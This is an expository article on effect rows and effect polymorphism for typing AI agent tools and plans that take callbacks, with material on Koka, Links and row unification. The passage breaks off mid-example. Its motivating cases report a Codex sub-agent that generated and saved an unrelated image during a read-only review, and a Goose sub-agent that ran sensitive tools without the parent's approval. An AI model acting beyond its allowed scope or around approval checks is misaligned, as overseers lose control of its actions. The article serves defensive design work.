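# Effect polymorphism and effect rows for agent tools that take callbacks and for composed plans

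## Agent tools that take functions, and types that record effects

An effect system is a type system that records what a function may do to the world outside it, as well as what kind of value it returns. Before a program runs, an ordinary type checker can establish that a function takes a file path and returns text. An effect system can also establish that the function may read files and never sends mail. Researchers have worked on effect systems since the 1980s, and in 2026 several groups applied them to agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses some of the actions. Functions that receive other functions cause much of the difficulty, because what they do depends on what they receive.

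### Agents, tools and plans

An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, and the program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as one that reads a file or lists mail. A plan is a program that combines several tool calls using variables, conditions and loops.

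Sometimes a developer writes the plan in advance, but increasingly the agent writes it on the spot. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that generate a short program combining several tools in one step, which uses fewer tokens than a string of separate calls and makes the tool use easier to audit. Somebody or something still has to do the audit, and the types in most languages help little because they don't record a function's effects. For example, a function `review` that turns a diff (a list of changes to some code) into text has the type `diff -> text` whether it only reads the diff or also mails it to a stranger.

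*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a design for an agent language with effects in its types, opens with a real case of this kind. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a sub-agent (a second agent it starts for part of the work) doing a read-only review of a diff. The sub-agent called an image-generation tool and saved an unrelated image outside the repository. Checking only for modified files in the repository would have revealed nothing wrong. The evidence is a single user's bug report, which a contributor to the project classed as model behaviour, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. However rare they are, the reviewer's parameter and return types are the same whether or not it makes images. Tan and colleagues blame behaviour hidden in callbacks, in closures (functions that carry variables from the place that created them) and in tool registries that can change while the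 program runs.

### Where tools receive functions

A callback is a function that a program passes to a tool for the tool to call. A tool is higher-order if it takes a callback or returns a function. Agent software has many such tools, though few are called higher-order.

In the simplest case, a search returns forty messages and the plan passes in a function to run on each one. Some designs avoid callbacks. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a design in which a model can write several dependent calls in one turn. A later call may take a field from an earlier result, or the same field from every item in a list, but may compute nothing else. Every action in such a program is written as a named call, so one can find out what the program may do by adding up the calls. This doesn't work with a callback, because the function is called by code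 inside the tool, where it is only a variable.

A "retry this" tool takes an action and runs it again if it fails. This is harmless when the action reads a page, but it can send the same email twice. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a finding by Li (2026) that frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

"Ask before doing this" takes an action and runs it only after a person agrees. Codex has an approval policy of this kind. According to OpenAI, the policy determines when Codex must ask first, for example before it leaves its sandbox, uses the network or runs commands outside a trusted set. An approval check covers only the actions that are routed through it. Tan and colleagues describe a bug in Goose, another agent, in which a parent session required approval for sensitive tools, but a sub-agent started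 in automatic mode and ran its tools without sending the parent's client any approval request.

A tool that runs a sub-agent also behaves like a higher-order tool, because the caller supplies instructions and a set of tools, which are functions the sub-agent can call. OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Subagents* notes that each sub-agent does its own model and tool work, so starting one can have any effect that its tools have.

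A tool that executes generated code receives the function as text. Odersky and colleagues built a tool server that accepts a snippet of Scala, compiles it with extra checks, and runs it only if it passes. The snippet can call library functions that take callbacks. One of them opens a directory, passes the callback an object for accessing the files, and invalidates that object when the callback returns.

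### Callbacks in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. A server offers the tools, and a client on the agent's side calls them. The arguments of a call are JSON data, so a client cannot pass a function. In earlier versions, however, a server could send requests back to the client while a call was still running. It could ask the user a question ("elicitation"), have the client's language model answer a prompt ("sampling"), or ask which directories it should work in ("roots"). Like a callback, each of these requests let the tool use code on the caller's side while the tool was still running.

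The version now in force carries the date 28 July 2026, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, plan its successor for 30 March 2027. Under the present rules, servers "must not initiate" requests (Model Context Protocol, 2026). What replaced them is the pattern set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026):

1. The client calls the tool.
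2. A server that needs something returns a result of the type `input_required`, with its requests inside. The call ends there.
3. The client collects the answers from the user, a model or its own settings.
4. The client makes the original call again, with the answers attached and with a string of saved state that it must hand back unread.
5. The server finishes the job or returns a further list of requests.

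So only the callback's form has changed. *Deprecated features*, a Model Context Protocol page for users of the Python kit, confirms that the embedded requests reach the same callback functions on the client as before.

Of the three kinds of request, the Model Context Protocol (2026) change list deprecates sampling and roots, along with a logging feature, and leaves elicitation alone. The deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but new software should not adopt them. Elicitation seems more likely to last. In the same release announcement, the database company Supabase welcomed the new pattern because its tools can now check with the user before running a query that would delete data. For sampling, the change list recommends that servers call a model provider directly. This makes effects harder to track, because a model query that used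 to pass visibly through the client now happens inside the server, where it is visible to the client only if the tool's description mentions it.

Every request from the client lists the kinds of callback the client supports, and the server may not send any other kind. If a client lists only elicitation, a tool can make it question the user but not query a model. This limits what the server can have the client do, but not what the server does itself. Because the client repeats the call in step 4, a tool that writes something and then asks a question has to record the write in its saved state, or it may write again.

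### Effect labels on function types

An effect, in the sense used here, is any action of a program beyond returning a value: reading mail, writing a file, querying a model. An effect label is the name that a type gives to one kind of effect. A function type with effects lists the labels after the return type:

`read_file : path -> text ! {file_read}`

The part in braces is the effect row, which describes the effects the function may perform when it is called. Creating `read_file`, storing it in a variable or passing it to another tool reads no file, so it performs no effect. The row belongs to the function's type because the function may be called far from where it was created, and the row must still be known there.

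A checker can work out a plan's row from the rows of its tools. In Tan and colleagues' core rules, a plain value contributes nothing, and a call contributes the row of the function it calls. Two steps in sequence contribute the union of their rows. A conditional contributes the union of both branches' rows, since either branch could run.

*Types and Effects*, an MIT thesis (Lucassen, 1987), proposed languages in which every expression has both a type and an effect. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) presented a system with three sorts of description: types for the value an expression may return, effects for its side effects, and regions for the area of memory where those side effects may occur. Lucassen and Gifford intended the system for parallel computers, which can run two expressions at the same time if they touch separate regions, but must respect their order if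 one writes to a region that the other reads.

Talpin and Jouvelot, in *Polymorphic type, region and effect inference*, describe the annotations required by a 1987 system of Gifford and colleagues as burdensome in real programs, and point to later work in which the compiler infers the effects. Tate and Leijen (2010) contrasted their design, which they meant programmers to read, with most effect systems, which still served optimisations inside the compiler. Their labels were coarse, such as "pure" and "io" (input and output). An "io" label shows that a plan interacts with the outside world, but not whether it reads a page or sends an email. Leijen (2013), in *Koka*, describes the language that grew out of this work, which combines several labels in a row and infers them.

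Kovalenko and Redchych credit Lucassen and Gifford and stay close to their original use of effects. From what each tool reads and writes, they compute which calls in an agent's record one could drop, merge or reorder. Most of the interest in effects for agents is instead in whether a plan may perform an action at all. Both uses need a complete list of effects. If the list includes effects that don't occur, a compiler can lose some speed, while an agent's checker can reject a harmless plan.

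### A running example

A small mail-and-files assistant will serve as the example throughout. It has seven basic tools, each with exactly one label.

| Tool | Type |
|---|---|
| `list_mail` | `() -> list<text> ! {mail_read}` |
| `send_mail` | `(address, text) -> () ! {mail_send}` |
| `read_file` | `path -> text ! {file_read}` |
| `write_file` | `(path, text) -> () ! {file_write}` |
| `fetch_page` | `url -> text ! {net}` |
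| `ask_user` | `text -> bool ! {ask}` |
| `summarise` | `text -> text ! {infer}` |

The label `infer` stands for a query to a language model, and `()` for "no value". Three higher-order tools complete the set:

- `each(items, f)` calls `f` on every item of a list and returns the list of results.
- `retry(n, f)` calls `f` until it succeeds, at most `n` times.
- `preview(f)` runs `f` with file writing switched off. Whenever `f` calls `write_file`, `preview` notes the path and the text, lets `f` carry on as if the write had gone through, and at the end returns the list of proposed writes.

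There is demand for something like `preview`. Tan and colleagues cite a user of the coding agent aider who wanted to review a patch before applying it. Aider's option for showing changes modified the files, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch.

The claims about this example assume that every action in a plan goes through one of the typed tools and that every tool's label is true. A `read_file` that secretly sent every path to a server on the internet would break this assumption, as would an extra tool that ran arbitrary shell commands under the label `file_read`. The published guarantees depend on similar assumptions. The ETAS proofs assume that the host system's basic operations produce no unreported effects, and Odersky and colleagues require that agent code reach the outside world only through the objects it has received for that purpose. How well the declarations of real tools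 meet this standard is a separate question.

### Soundness, precision and the declared bound

Here is a plan for the assistant:

```
plan digest():
  messages  = list_mail()
  summaries = each(messages, summarise)
  if length(messages) > 20:
    write_file("digest.txt", join(summaries))
  return join(summaries)
```

With thirty messages in the mailbox, a run performs `mail_read`, `infer` and `file_write`. With five messages, it performs `mail_read` and `infer`. If the mailbox is empty, it performs only `mail_read`, because `each` has no messages to call `summarise` on.

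Let E(r) be the set of labels that a run r performs, and let A be the union of E(r) over all possible runs, covering every input and every answer that tools and models might return. Let I be the row that the checker infers. Soundness guarantees that A ⊆ I, so no run performs an effect missing from the type. A spurious label is a member of I that no possible run performs, and so is not in A. A row is more precise when it has fewer spurious labels, and exact when I = A. For `digest`, A is `{mail_read, infer, file_write}`.

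A checker that gave every plan all seven labels would be sound but useless. No checker can be exact for every program, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether some run reaches a given line. A sound checker must therefore sometimes list effects that can't happen. If `digest` contained a call to `send_mail` under the condition `length(messages) < 0`, the rule for conditionals would add `mail_send` to the row, although no mailbox holds fewer than zero messages. Odersky and colleagues state that the sets in their types over-approximate what a value can reach.

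How much this matters depends on the declared bound D, which is the set of effects that a person or policy allows the plan. D is fixed before the check, and the checker accepts the plan if I ⊆ D. If the analysis is sound, every run r of an accepted plan satisfies E(r) ⊆ A ⊆ I ⊆ D, so no effect outside D can occur. A spurious label matters only if it is outside D, because the checker then rejects the plan even if it is harmless.

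The checker can also reject a plan that has no spurious labels. Suppose the user allows `digest` only `mail_read` and `infer`, and there are five messages today. The checker rejects the plan because of `file_write`, although today's run would have written nothing. To the user this looks like the same false alarm as the impossible `send_mail`, but here some possible run does write the file. The gap is between A, what the plan can do, and E(r), what it does in one run. Better inference cannot close this gap, because a type describes all runs together. The remedies are to change the plan, for instance by splitting off the part that writes, or to let the plan run and stop it if it reaches the write.

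The Codex reviewer shows why one would want a type to cover actions that most runs never take. The sub-agent may produce an image in almost none of its reviews, but any run can call the image tool if it is available, so a sound row for the reviewer has to include whatever label that tool carries for saving files. With a bound of `{file_read, infer}`, the checker would have rejected the reviewer before it ran.

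All of this assumes that the checker has a usable row for `each`, which the rules above do not supply. The right row for a call to `each` depends on the function that the caller passes in. `each` has no effects of its own, but if the checker gave it the empty row, the row of `digest` would lack `infer`, and a plan that ran `send_mail` over a list of addresses would pass a bound that forbids mail. If `each` had all seven labels instead, the row of `digest` would be sound but would include four spurious labels: `mail_send`, `file_read`, `net` and `ask`.

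## One type for a tool that accepts any callback

The body of `each` is the same code whatever function it receives, and only the effects of that function vary from call to call. A developer can type such a tool in at least three ways, and two callbacks are enough to compare them. One is `summarise`. The other has to be a small wrapper, because `send_mail` takes two arguments and `each` supplies one:

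`invite(a) = send_mail(a, "Meeting at ten")`

Its type is `address -> () ! {mail_send}`.

### Three types for `each`

The most literal solution is a separate copy of the tool for every row:

`each_infer : (list<a>, a -> b ! {infer}) -> list<b> ! {infer}`

The type variables `a` and `b` stand for the types of the items and the results. With `summarise` the row is exact. But the checker rejects `each_infer(addresses, invite)` because `mail_send` is not in `{infer}`, so the developer has to write `each_mail` with the same body. Seven labels allow 2^7 = 128 rows, and an eighth would double that. Users won't need all of them, but a library author can't know which ones they will want.

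A single type can cover every case by assuming the worst. Let `All` be the row of all seven labels:

`each_any : (list<a>, a -> b ! All) -> list<b> ! All`

Both callbacks fit, since a function with few effects can be used where the type permits more. But either call now has the row `All`, in which six of the seven labels are spurious, and a user who forbids mail can no longer run `each_any` with `summarise`. A developer can cause this problem just by leaving effects out. In Tan and colleagues' ETAS, a function specification with no effect bound admits every operation.

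The remaining type puts a row variable `e` in two places, on the callback and on the tool:

`each : ∀ a b e. (list<a>, a -> b ! e) -> list<b> ! e`

The quantifier ∀ means "for all". The checker replaces `e` in both places with `{infer}` for `each(messages, summarise)` and with `{mail_send}` for `each(addresses, invite)`.

| Type of `each` | Row with `summarise` | Row with `invite` | Definitions |
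|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per row | `{infer}` | `{mail_send}` | one for each row in use |
| Every effect assumed | all seven labels | all seven labels | one |
| Effect variable | `{infer}` | `{mail_send}` | one |

With the variable, `digest` gets the row `{mail_read, infer, file_write}` and no spurious label. A plan that runs `invite` over a list of addresses fails any bound that forbids mail.

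This third version is effect-polymorphic. A function is effect-polymorphic in `e` if its type begins with ∀`e` and two rules apply. When the checker examines the body, it treats `e` as an unknown row and assumes nothing about it. When somebody uses the function, they may replace `e` with any row, but it must be the same row wherever `e` occurs. *Handle with Care* (Biernacki, Piróg and colleagues, 2018) states both rules for a small language close to the core of Koka.

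Koka's standard list function `map` has the same type as `each`. *A Mechanized Theory of the Box Calculus* (2023) gives the signature as `fun map(xs: list<a>, f: a -> e b): e list<b>`, with the effect in front of the result type. Every higher-order function needs an extra name in its signature, here `e`. *Let Functions Speak* (2026) sketches a way to avoid this by declaring a function pure apart from whatever its parameter `f` does. Not every language for agents has effect variables. The polymorphic types in Tan and colleagues' core language range over types but not over rows, so one could write only the first two versions of `each` in it.

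### Latent effects

All three types rely on the rule, which Leijen also states for Koka, that a function's effects occur only when it is called. Researchers therefore call the row on a function's type its latent effect. In Biernacki and colleagues' rules, an expression that creates a function has the empty row, and the arrow in the function's type carries the row of its body. An expression that calls the function has that row.

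In `each(messages, summarise)`, the label `infer` enters the plan's row only because `each` may call its callback. The second `e` in the type of `each` records this possibility. A tool that only counted its callback's parameters would not need a second `e`.

### Callbacks that run rarely, later or elsewhere

Some tools call their callback only if something goes wrong. Suppose `or_else(f, g)` runs `f` and calls `g` if `f` fails:

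`or_else : ∀ a e. (() -> a ! e, () -> a ! e) -> a ! e`

If `f` reads a saved copy of a page and `g` fetches the page, then `e` must cover both, and the call has the row `{file_read, net}`. The label `net` would be spurious only if `f` could never fail, so it belongs in the row even if the file is rarely missing. Similarly, Koka's `catch` runs an action and passes any exception to a second function, whose effects count whether or not an exception occurs.

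A tool may also store the callback and return at once. For a queue of jobs, two functions share the work:

`later : ∀ e. (queue<e>, () -> () ! e) -> () ! {}`

`run_all : ∀ e. queue<e> -> () ! e`

Adding a job performs none of the job's effects, so the empty row on `later` is right. Koka would record the change to the queue in memory, but the assistant's seven labels don't include that effect. The variable is now in the queue's type instead of the row, and it returns to the row when `run_all` empties the queue. If the type were plain `queue`, it would not record the latent effect. A plan could then add `invite` to the queue, and the code that later sent the mail would have a row without `mail_send`.

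Storing a callback can require an effect variable even in a design meant to do mostly without them. *Modal Effect Types* (2024) gives the example of a `fork` operation that receives a function to run as a separate process. Without a variable, the new process can use only the process operations `fork` and `suspend`. To let it do anything else, the type of `fork` needs an effect variable `e`.

Then there are tools that return the callback inside another function:

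`delay : ∀ a b e. (a -> b ! e, a) -> (() -> b ! e) ! {}`

Tang and Lindley (2025), in *Rows and Capabilities as Modal Effects*, discuss a function of this shape, which takes a callback and returns a function that waits for the argument. Supplying the callback is pure, and only the returned function carries the variable, so a plan that ends with `return delay(invite, stranger)` has the empty row and passes every bound, even `{}`. The check is correct about the plan itself, which sends nothing, but the mail goes out if the harness calls the returned function. A bound on a plan must therefore also cover the latent effects in the plan's return type, or the harness must check the returned function before calling it.

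Finally, a tool can have effects of its own. This version of `each` asks the user before every call:

`confirm_each : ∀ a b e. (list<a>, a -> b ! e) -> list<b> ! {ask | e}`

The row `{ask | e}` means the label `ask` together with whatever `e` stands for. With `invite` as the callback it becomes `{ask, mail_send}`, and with `summarise` it becomes `{ask, infer}`. *Abstraction-Safe Effect Handlers via Tunneling* (Zhang and Myers, 2019) gives an example from ordinary programming, a function that walks through a tree and yields each element that passes a test. Its effects are `Yield` plus the effects of the test.

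A row variable can be useful even in the type of a function that takes no callback. In *Liberating Effects with Rows and Handlers*, Hillerström and Lindley program a game in Links, a language for web applications. Their function `move` takes a player and a number, and its effect row consists of `Move` and a variable. The variable lets other code call `move` where further effects occur.

### What the quantifier rules out for the author

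Calls to the exact copy `each_mail` and the polymorphic `each` both have the row `{mail_send}` when used to send invitations, but the two types put different limits on what the tool's author can write. Somebody could add a line to the body of `each_mail` that sends the whole list to an outside address. The type would still fit, because `mail_send` is already in the row, and a user who had allowed mail would notice nothing. The checker would reject `each` if its body contained the same line.

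The reasoning behind this is an argument from parametricity, the principle that code written for every possible type must treat all types alike. Applied to effects, it has five premises:

1. Every basic tool carries its true label, so the body of `each` can perform an effect only by calling something whose row contains it.
2. The checker examines the body once, with `e` unknown, and accepts it only if the row of the body fits within `e`.
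3. No label fits within an unknown row, since `e` might turn out to be `{}`. In Biernacki and colleagues' rules only the empty row and `e` itself fit.
4. The callback is the only function within reach of the body that has the row `e`.
5. The body cannot find out, while it runs, which row `e` stands for.

The first four premises imply that every effect in a run of `each` happens inside a call to `f`. The same is true of `confirm_each`, except that `ask` can also happen outside those calls, because the type of `confirm_each` lists it. The fifth premise adds that `each` behaves the same way whatever effects its callback has, as long as the callback returns the same values.

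Biernacki and colleagues turned this into a theorem and checked it with the Coq proof assistant. They compare two runs of a polymorphic function with different callbacks. They let the variable `e` stand for any relation that pairs effects in one run with effects, or with ordinary computation, in the other. Their main theorem implies that for every such relation, related callbacks give related results.

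In their worked example, one callback returns 5, and the other requests a number from its surroundings, where a handler (code that intercepts an effect and determines what happens instead) always supplies 5. The proof uses a relation with a single entry, which pairs the plain computation with the request and the answer 5 with the answer 5, so no surrounding program can detect which callback the function received. *Cambria* (2026) contains a similar theorem for a language whose effects take parameters.

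This is useful for testing. If a developer replaces `summarise` with a stub that returns the texts the model would have returned, `each` makes the same calls in the same order as it would with the real model.

The guarantee still allows `each` to skip items or call `f` twice on the same address. It also allows `each` to never finish, unless the language has a label for failing to finish, as Koka does. `each` cannot call `f` on an address that isn't in the list, but that is because of the type variable `a`, not `e`. Since `a` could be any type, the body has no way to construct a value of that type and can only pass `f` items from the list. A tool with the parameter `list<address>` in place of `list<a>` could call `invite` on an address that isn't in the list, and its row would be the same.

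### Casts, reflection and run-time inspection

Each premise can fail in a real language. The first fails if the language lets code hide its effects. Haskell's types normally show effects, but its `unsafePerformIO` function performs input and output behind a pure type. In ELBA, a system described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), a model writes Haskell programs that must pass the type checker before they run. To address this problem, ELBA restricts the model's programs to Safe Haskell, a part of the language without such functions.

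ELBA also shows how easily trusted code can omit a label. Its function `agent` queries a model for a program, then checks and runs it. When the expected result is a plain `Int`, the generated program cannot have any effects. But `agent` has still queried a model, and the type `Int` does not record that query. Among the mail assistant's labels, the missing one would be `infer`.

Reflection, which lets a program load or examine code while it runs, causes a related problem. *Intensional Effect Polymorphism* (Long, Liu and Rajan, 2015) includes an example in which a web page reads the name of an advertisement's class from a file and then loads that class. Before the program runs, a checker can see only the declared interface. If it assumes that the interface has no effects and the loaded class does have some, the first premise is false.

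Long and colleagues respond with a language in which code can inspect effects at run time, which deliberately removes the fifth premise. The web page runs the advertisement only if inspection shows that it does not change the address of the site's search page. In another example, a method applies an unknown operation to each of two numbers. It runs the two applications in parallel if their effects cannot interfere, as with a hash function that has no effects, and one after the other if they can, as with an operation that keeps a running total. Run-time inspection is more precise here, since a purely static checker would have to forbid the parallel version for every operation.

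A tool that can test its callback's effects may treat callbacks differently according to those effects. For example, a version of `each` could call harmless callbacks once and mail-sending callbacks twice. If the checker also let the code after a successful test use the labels that the test found, a tool with the row `e` could send mail of its own whenever its callback was allowed to. So the argument holds only if the language has no such tests, or at least if the tools don't use them. Handlers can cause trouble too. Zhang and Myers show that a tool that intercepts one of its own effects may accidentally intercept the same effect coming from its callback, which makes the tool's behaviour depend on what `e` stands for.

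### The callback decides the plan's row

If the premises hold, the type of `each` is as precise as the type of such a tool can be: for any row that replaces `e`, a callback that performs those effects makes `each` perform them. But this does not settle whether a given plan can send mail. Consider a plan that itself takes a callback:

```
plan for_each_message(f):
  return each(list_mail(), f)
```

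The plan's row is `{mail_read | e}`. The bound `{mail_read, infer}` allows `mail_read`, but the checker can't tell whether it allows `e` until it knows more about the callback. It can wait until somebody calls the plan with a known function, then accept `summarise` and reject a callback that sends mail. Alternatively, the developer can restrict the parameter in advance to callbacks whose effects are within `{infer}`, or to pure callbacks. The checker can then check the plan on its own, but the plan is less reusable.

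Waiting for the callback helps only if its effect row is informative. If `f` comes from a registry of tools with no declared effects, a careful checker must treat its row as `All`. Then `e` becomes `All`, and checking the polymorphic `each` gives the same useless result as checking `each_any`.

Sometimes a model has not yet written the callback when the checker examines the plan. Zhou and colleagues let developers pass calls to `agent` into ordinary list functions. In one example, `map` applies an agent to a list of raw dates, and a second function sorts the results by year. Haskell's type checker infers from the sorting function that the agent must turn text into a `Date`, with no effects. ELBA gives this type to the model, rejects any program that doesn't fit it, and sends back the type error so the model can try again. The surrounding code therefore fixes the callback's effect row, and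 the model has to write a function that stays within it.

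## Effect rows in Koka and Links

A checker can combine effect rows by taking their union as long as it knows every label. The row `{ask | e}` on `confirm_each` contains an unknown, `e`, so the checker also needs exact rules for when two such rows are equal and a way to solve equations between them. Koka and Links both provide these, and differ mainly in whether a row may contain the same label more than once.

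### Grammar and equality

A Koka row has one of these forms, here in the notation of the mail assistant:

```
r ::= {}         the empty row
    | e          a row variable
    | {l | r}    the label l added to the row r
```

A row with several labels is shorthand for nested rows. `{mail_read, infer | e}` stands for `{mail_read | {infer | e}}`, and `{mail_read, infer}` stands for `{mail_read | {infer | {}}}`. Each level of nesting adds one label, so every row is a list of labels followed by a single tail. The row is closed if the tail is `{}` and open if the tail is a variable. A closed row admits only the labels it lists. The grammar has no row with two variables and no variable that stands for a single label.

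Koka uses angle brackets for rows, as in `<div,exn|e>`. It gives every type a kind, which classifies types as types classify values, so that a program can't use a row where a value type belongs. Koka's *std/core/types*, the library module that defines the built-in types, uses the kind `E` for rows, `X` for single labels and `V` for the types of values.

Leijen defines equality of rows by a few rules. Every row equals itself, and equality is transitive. Adding the same label to two equal rows gives equal rows. Two neighbouring labels may change places, provided that they are different:

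`{l1, l2 | r} = {l2, l1 | r}`  if `l1 ≠ l2`

Labels in an effect row can swap places if their names differ, so `{mail_read, infer}` equals `{infer, mail_read}`. No rule removes a repeated label, so `{infer, infer}` is a different row from `{infer}`. Swapping ignores a label's parameter, so Koka's `state<int>`, the effect of using a stored integer, can't swap with `state<bool>`.

Leijen calls such labels scoped labels. He took them from his earlier design for records, where a new field may have the same name as an old one. *Row Effects*, a chapter of an online book about implementing type systems, likewise reuses its record rows for effects. The only difference is that an effect label carries no value.

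### Handling the same effect twice

Repeated labels are useful because handlers remove labels. With `exn` as the label for throwing an exception, the type of Koka's `catch`, which takes an action and a recovery function, is

`catch : ∀ a e. (() -> a ! {exn | e}, exception -> a ! e) -> a ! e`

The action may throw, and the call as a whole has only the effects in `e`.

Suppose a plan fetches a page and, if that fails, reads a saved copy. Reading the copy can fail too, so the recovery function has `exn` in its row, and `e` must be `{exn | e'}` for some `e'`. The action then has the row `{exn, exn | e'}`, and the call has `{exn | e'}`. This `catch` handles one `exn`, and the other remains in the call's row for whatever `catch` surrounds the call. This is correct because an exception from the recovery function escapes the call.

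In a system without repeated labels, `{exn | e}` needs a side condition that `e` lacks `exn`. That condition would make the example impossible to type.

Repeating a label in a row also lets a developer choose which of two nested handlers receives an effect. Leijen describes a function `inject` that makes an action's exceptions skip the nearest `catch` and changes the action's row from `{exn | e}` to `{exn, exn | e}`. A developer can wrap library calls in `inject`, handle their own code's exceptions in the nearest `catch`, and leave the library's exceptions to an outer handler. An implementation can attach a level number to each exception. `inject` raises the number, while `catch` intercepts exceptions at level zero and lowers the number on the others.

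Duplicate labels mainly help type inference. *Type Directed Compilation of Row-typed Algebraic Effects* (Leijen, 2016) reports few other practical uses for them, but no drawbacks. If rows were sets, the equation `{exn | e} = {exn}` would have two solutions, `e = {}` and `e = {exn}`, and the checker would have to guess or keep track of both. When labels can repeat, the only solution is `e = {}`.

### Present and absent labels in Links

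Links takes the other route. In the 2016 version that Hillerström and Lindley describe, a label occurs at most once in a row, and each label has a marker:

```
R ::= l : P ; R  |  ρ  |  ·
P ::= Pre(A)  |  Abs  |  θ
```

Here `ρ` is a row variable and `·` is the empty row. `Pre(A)` means the operation `l` may occur and has type `A`, `Abs` means it cannot occur, and `θ` is a variable that can become either `Pre(A)` or `Abs`. The order of labels doesn't matter. Links uses kinds to enforce the limit of one occurrence per label. The kind of a row variable lists the labels that the variable cannot contain.

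In Links, an absent label has a minus sign, as in `Move-`, and a label with a variable marker has the variable in braces, as in `Cheat{p}`. Leijen shows what `catch` would look like with markers. The action's `exn` is present, while the `exn` of the recovery function and that of the result share a variable marker, so both become present if recovery can throw. This types the example with the saved page but adds one more variable to the signature.

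In return, a Links row can exclude a label and leave everything else open. A developer could write a version of `each` that takes any callback except one that sends mail:

`each_no_mail : ∀ a b e. (list<a>, a -> b ! {mail_send- | e}) -> list<b> ! {mail_send- | e}`

In Koka, one would have to write a closed row listing the six other labels. Leijen accepts that this is less modular but says it had not caused problems in practice. Before Links had handlers, its effect system already used exclusion to keep database queries free of the label `wild`, which covers input and output, randomness and running forever.

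Closed rows seem safer for an agent's tools. If somebody adds an eighth label, such as `payment`, a closed row excludes it until someone adds it to the row, but `each_no_mail` would immediately accept callbacks that make payments.

The markers can also force a label into the row of a computation that never performs it. In Hillerström and Lindley's game, a handler called `checker` inspects every move and signals `Cheat` if the move is illegal, so `Cheat` must be present in the handler's output row. Because the handler passes `Cheat` through, the label must also be present in the row of the game it handles, even though the game never signals it. Didier Rémy's finer system, which gives a label a type whether or not it is present, avoids this. An earlier version of Links used that system, but the developers dropped it because it seemed counterintuitive for records.

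### Inference with row equations

Koka and Links both infer effects with an extension of Hindley-Milner, the method on which type inference in ML and Haskell is based. The checker assigns a variable to each unknown type and derives equations from how the code uses each value. For instance, if the code calls `f(3)`, `f` must be a function that takes a number. The checker solves the equations by unification, which finds the most general replacement for the variables that makes both sides of each equation equal. When a definition is complete, the checker binds any remaining variables with ∀.

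With effect rows, every function type includes a row, and every expression has its own row. Leijen's rule for a call `f(x)` requires three rows to be equal: the rows of the expressions `f` and `x`, and the latent effect of the function. Koka has no rule that forms a union of rows. Taken literally, the call rule would reject almost every plan, since a plan that calls both `list_mail` and `summarise` needs one row, and their effects, `{mail_read}` and `{infer}`, are not equal.

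The checker solves this by opening the rows. Each time a plan mentions a named function, the checker replaces the closed row in the function's type with an open one that ends in a fresh variable, so `list_mail` has the row `{mail_read | e1}` at one use and `{mail_read | e2}` at the next. This is sound because it is always safe to assume that a function may have more effects than it does. Even pure functions need opening. Without it, a call to the identity function would fail to type-check if its argument could throw an exception, because the function's row is `{}` and the argument's row contains `exn`.

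After inference Koka goes the other way. If the tail variable of a function's row occurs nowhere else in its type, it tells a reader nothing, and Koka closes the row before showing it. Koka closes and reopens rows only for named definitions. A function's parameter keeps a single type throughout the body, and treating parameters in the same way would cost the system its principal types. (A principal type is a most general type, from which all the other valid types of an expression follow by replacing variables.)

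Koka adds a ∀ only to the types of expressions with an empty row, and the queue of jobs from the previous section shows why. Suppose a plan creates an empty queue and the checker gives it the type `∀ e. queue<e>`. The plan could then treat the queue as a `queue<{mail_send}>` when adding `invite` and as a `queue<{}>` when emptying it, so the mail would go out under an empty row. Creating a mutable queue allocates memory, which is an effect, so Koka leaves `e` as one unknown row that the first job helps to determine. ML has the same problem with mutable lists and avoids it with a rule about the expression's syntactic form.

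### Solving an equation between two rows

To unify `{l | r1}` with a row `r2`, Koka's algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Search `r2` for the label `l`, skipping over different labels. If the search finds `l`, take it out and call the remainder `r3`.
2. If the search reaches a variable `e` without finding `l`, replace `e` with `{l | e'}`, where `e'` is fresh, and then take out `l`. If the search reaches `{}`, fail.
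3. Check that the tail of `r1` is not a variable that the search has just replaced. If it is, fail.
4. Unify `r1` with `r3`.

To unify `{mail_read | e1}` with `{infer | e2}`, the algorithm searches the second row for `mail_read`. It skips `infer` and reaches `e2`, so `e2` becomes `{mail_read | e3}` and the remainder of the second row is `{infer | e3}`. The search leaves `e1`, the tail of the first row, unchanged. The algorithm then unifies `e1` with the remainder, so `e1` becomes `{infer | e3}`. The two original rows are now `{mail_read, infer | e3}` and `{infer, mail_read | e3}`, which are equal because different labels can be reordered.

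The equation `{mail_read | e}` = `{infer | e}` has no solution. If a finite row `e` contains `mail_read` n times, the left side contains it n + 1 times and the right side contains it n times.

The check on tails in step 3 makes the algorithm terminate. Without it, the algorithm would replace `e` with `{mail_read | e'}` and then unify `{mail_read | e'}` with `{infer | e'}`, which is the same problem with a new variable, so it would loop forever. Hindley-Milner inference checks that no variable stands for a type containing itself, but that check does not catch this loop because the new variable is fresh each time.

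A plan can produce such an equation. Suppose that `after_mail(f)` returns a function that lists the mail and then runs `f`, and `after_model(f)` returns one that queries a model first:

`after_mail : ∀ a e. (() -> a ! e) -> (() -> a ! {mail_read | e}) ! {}`

`after_model : ∀ a e. (() -> a ! e) -> (() -> a ! {infer | e}) ! {}`

A plan might take `f` as a parameter and return one of these two functions, depending on a condition. One branch then has the row `{mail_read | e}` and the other has `{infer | e}`, where `e` is the row of `f`. The branches must have equal types, so the checker rejects the plan. A system that treats effects as sets would accept it, since `mail_read`, `infer` and the effects of `f` together cover both cases. In Koka, the developer has to add the missing label to each branch with a function like `inject`.

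### A pipeline, line by line

Here is a simpler version of `digest`, which always writes the file:

```
plan save_digest():
  messages  = list_mail()
  summaries = each(messages, summarise)
  write_file("digest.txt", join(summaries))
```

Every line must have the same row, which is also the row of the plan.

The first line uses `list_mail` with the opened row `{mail_read | e1}`. The plan's row is therefore `{mail_read | e1}`, and `messages` is a list of texts.

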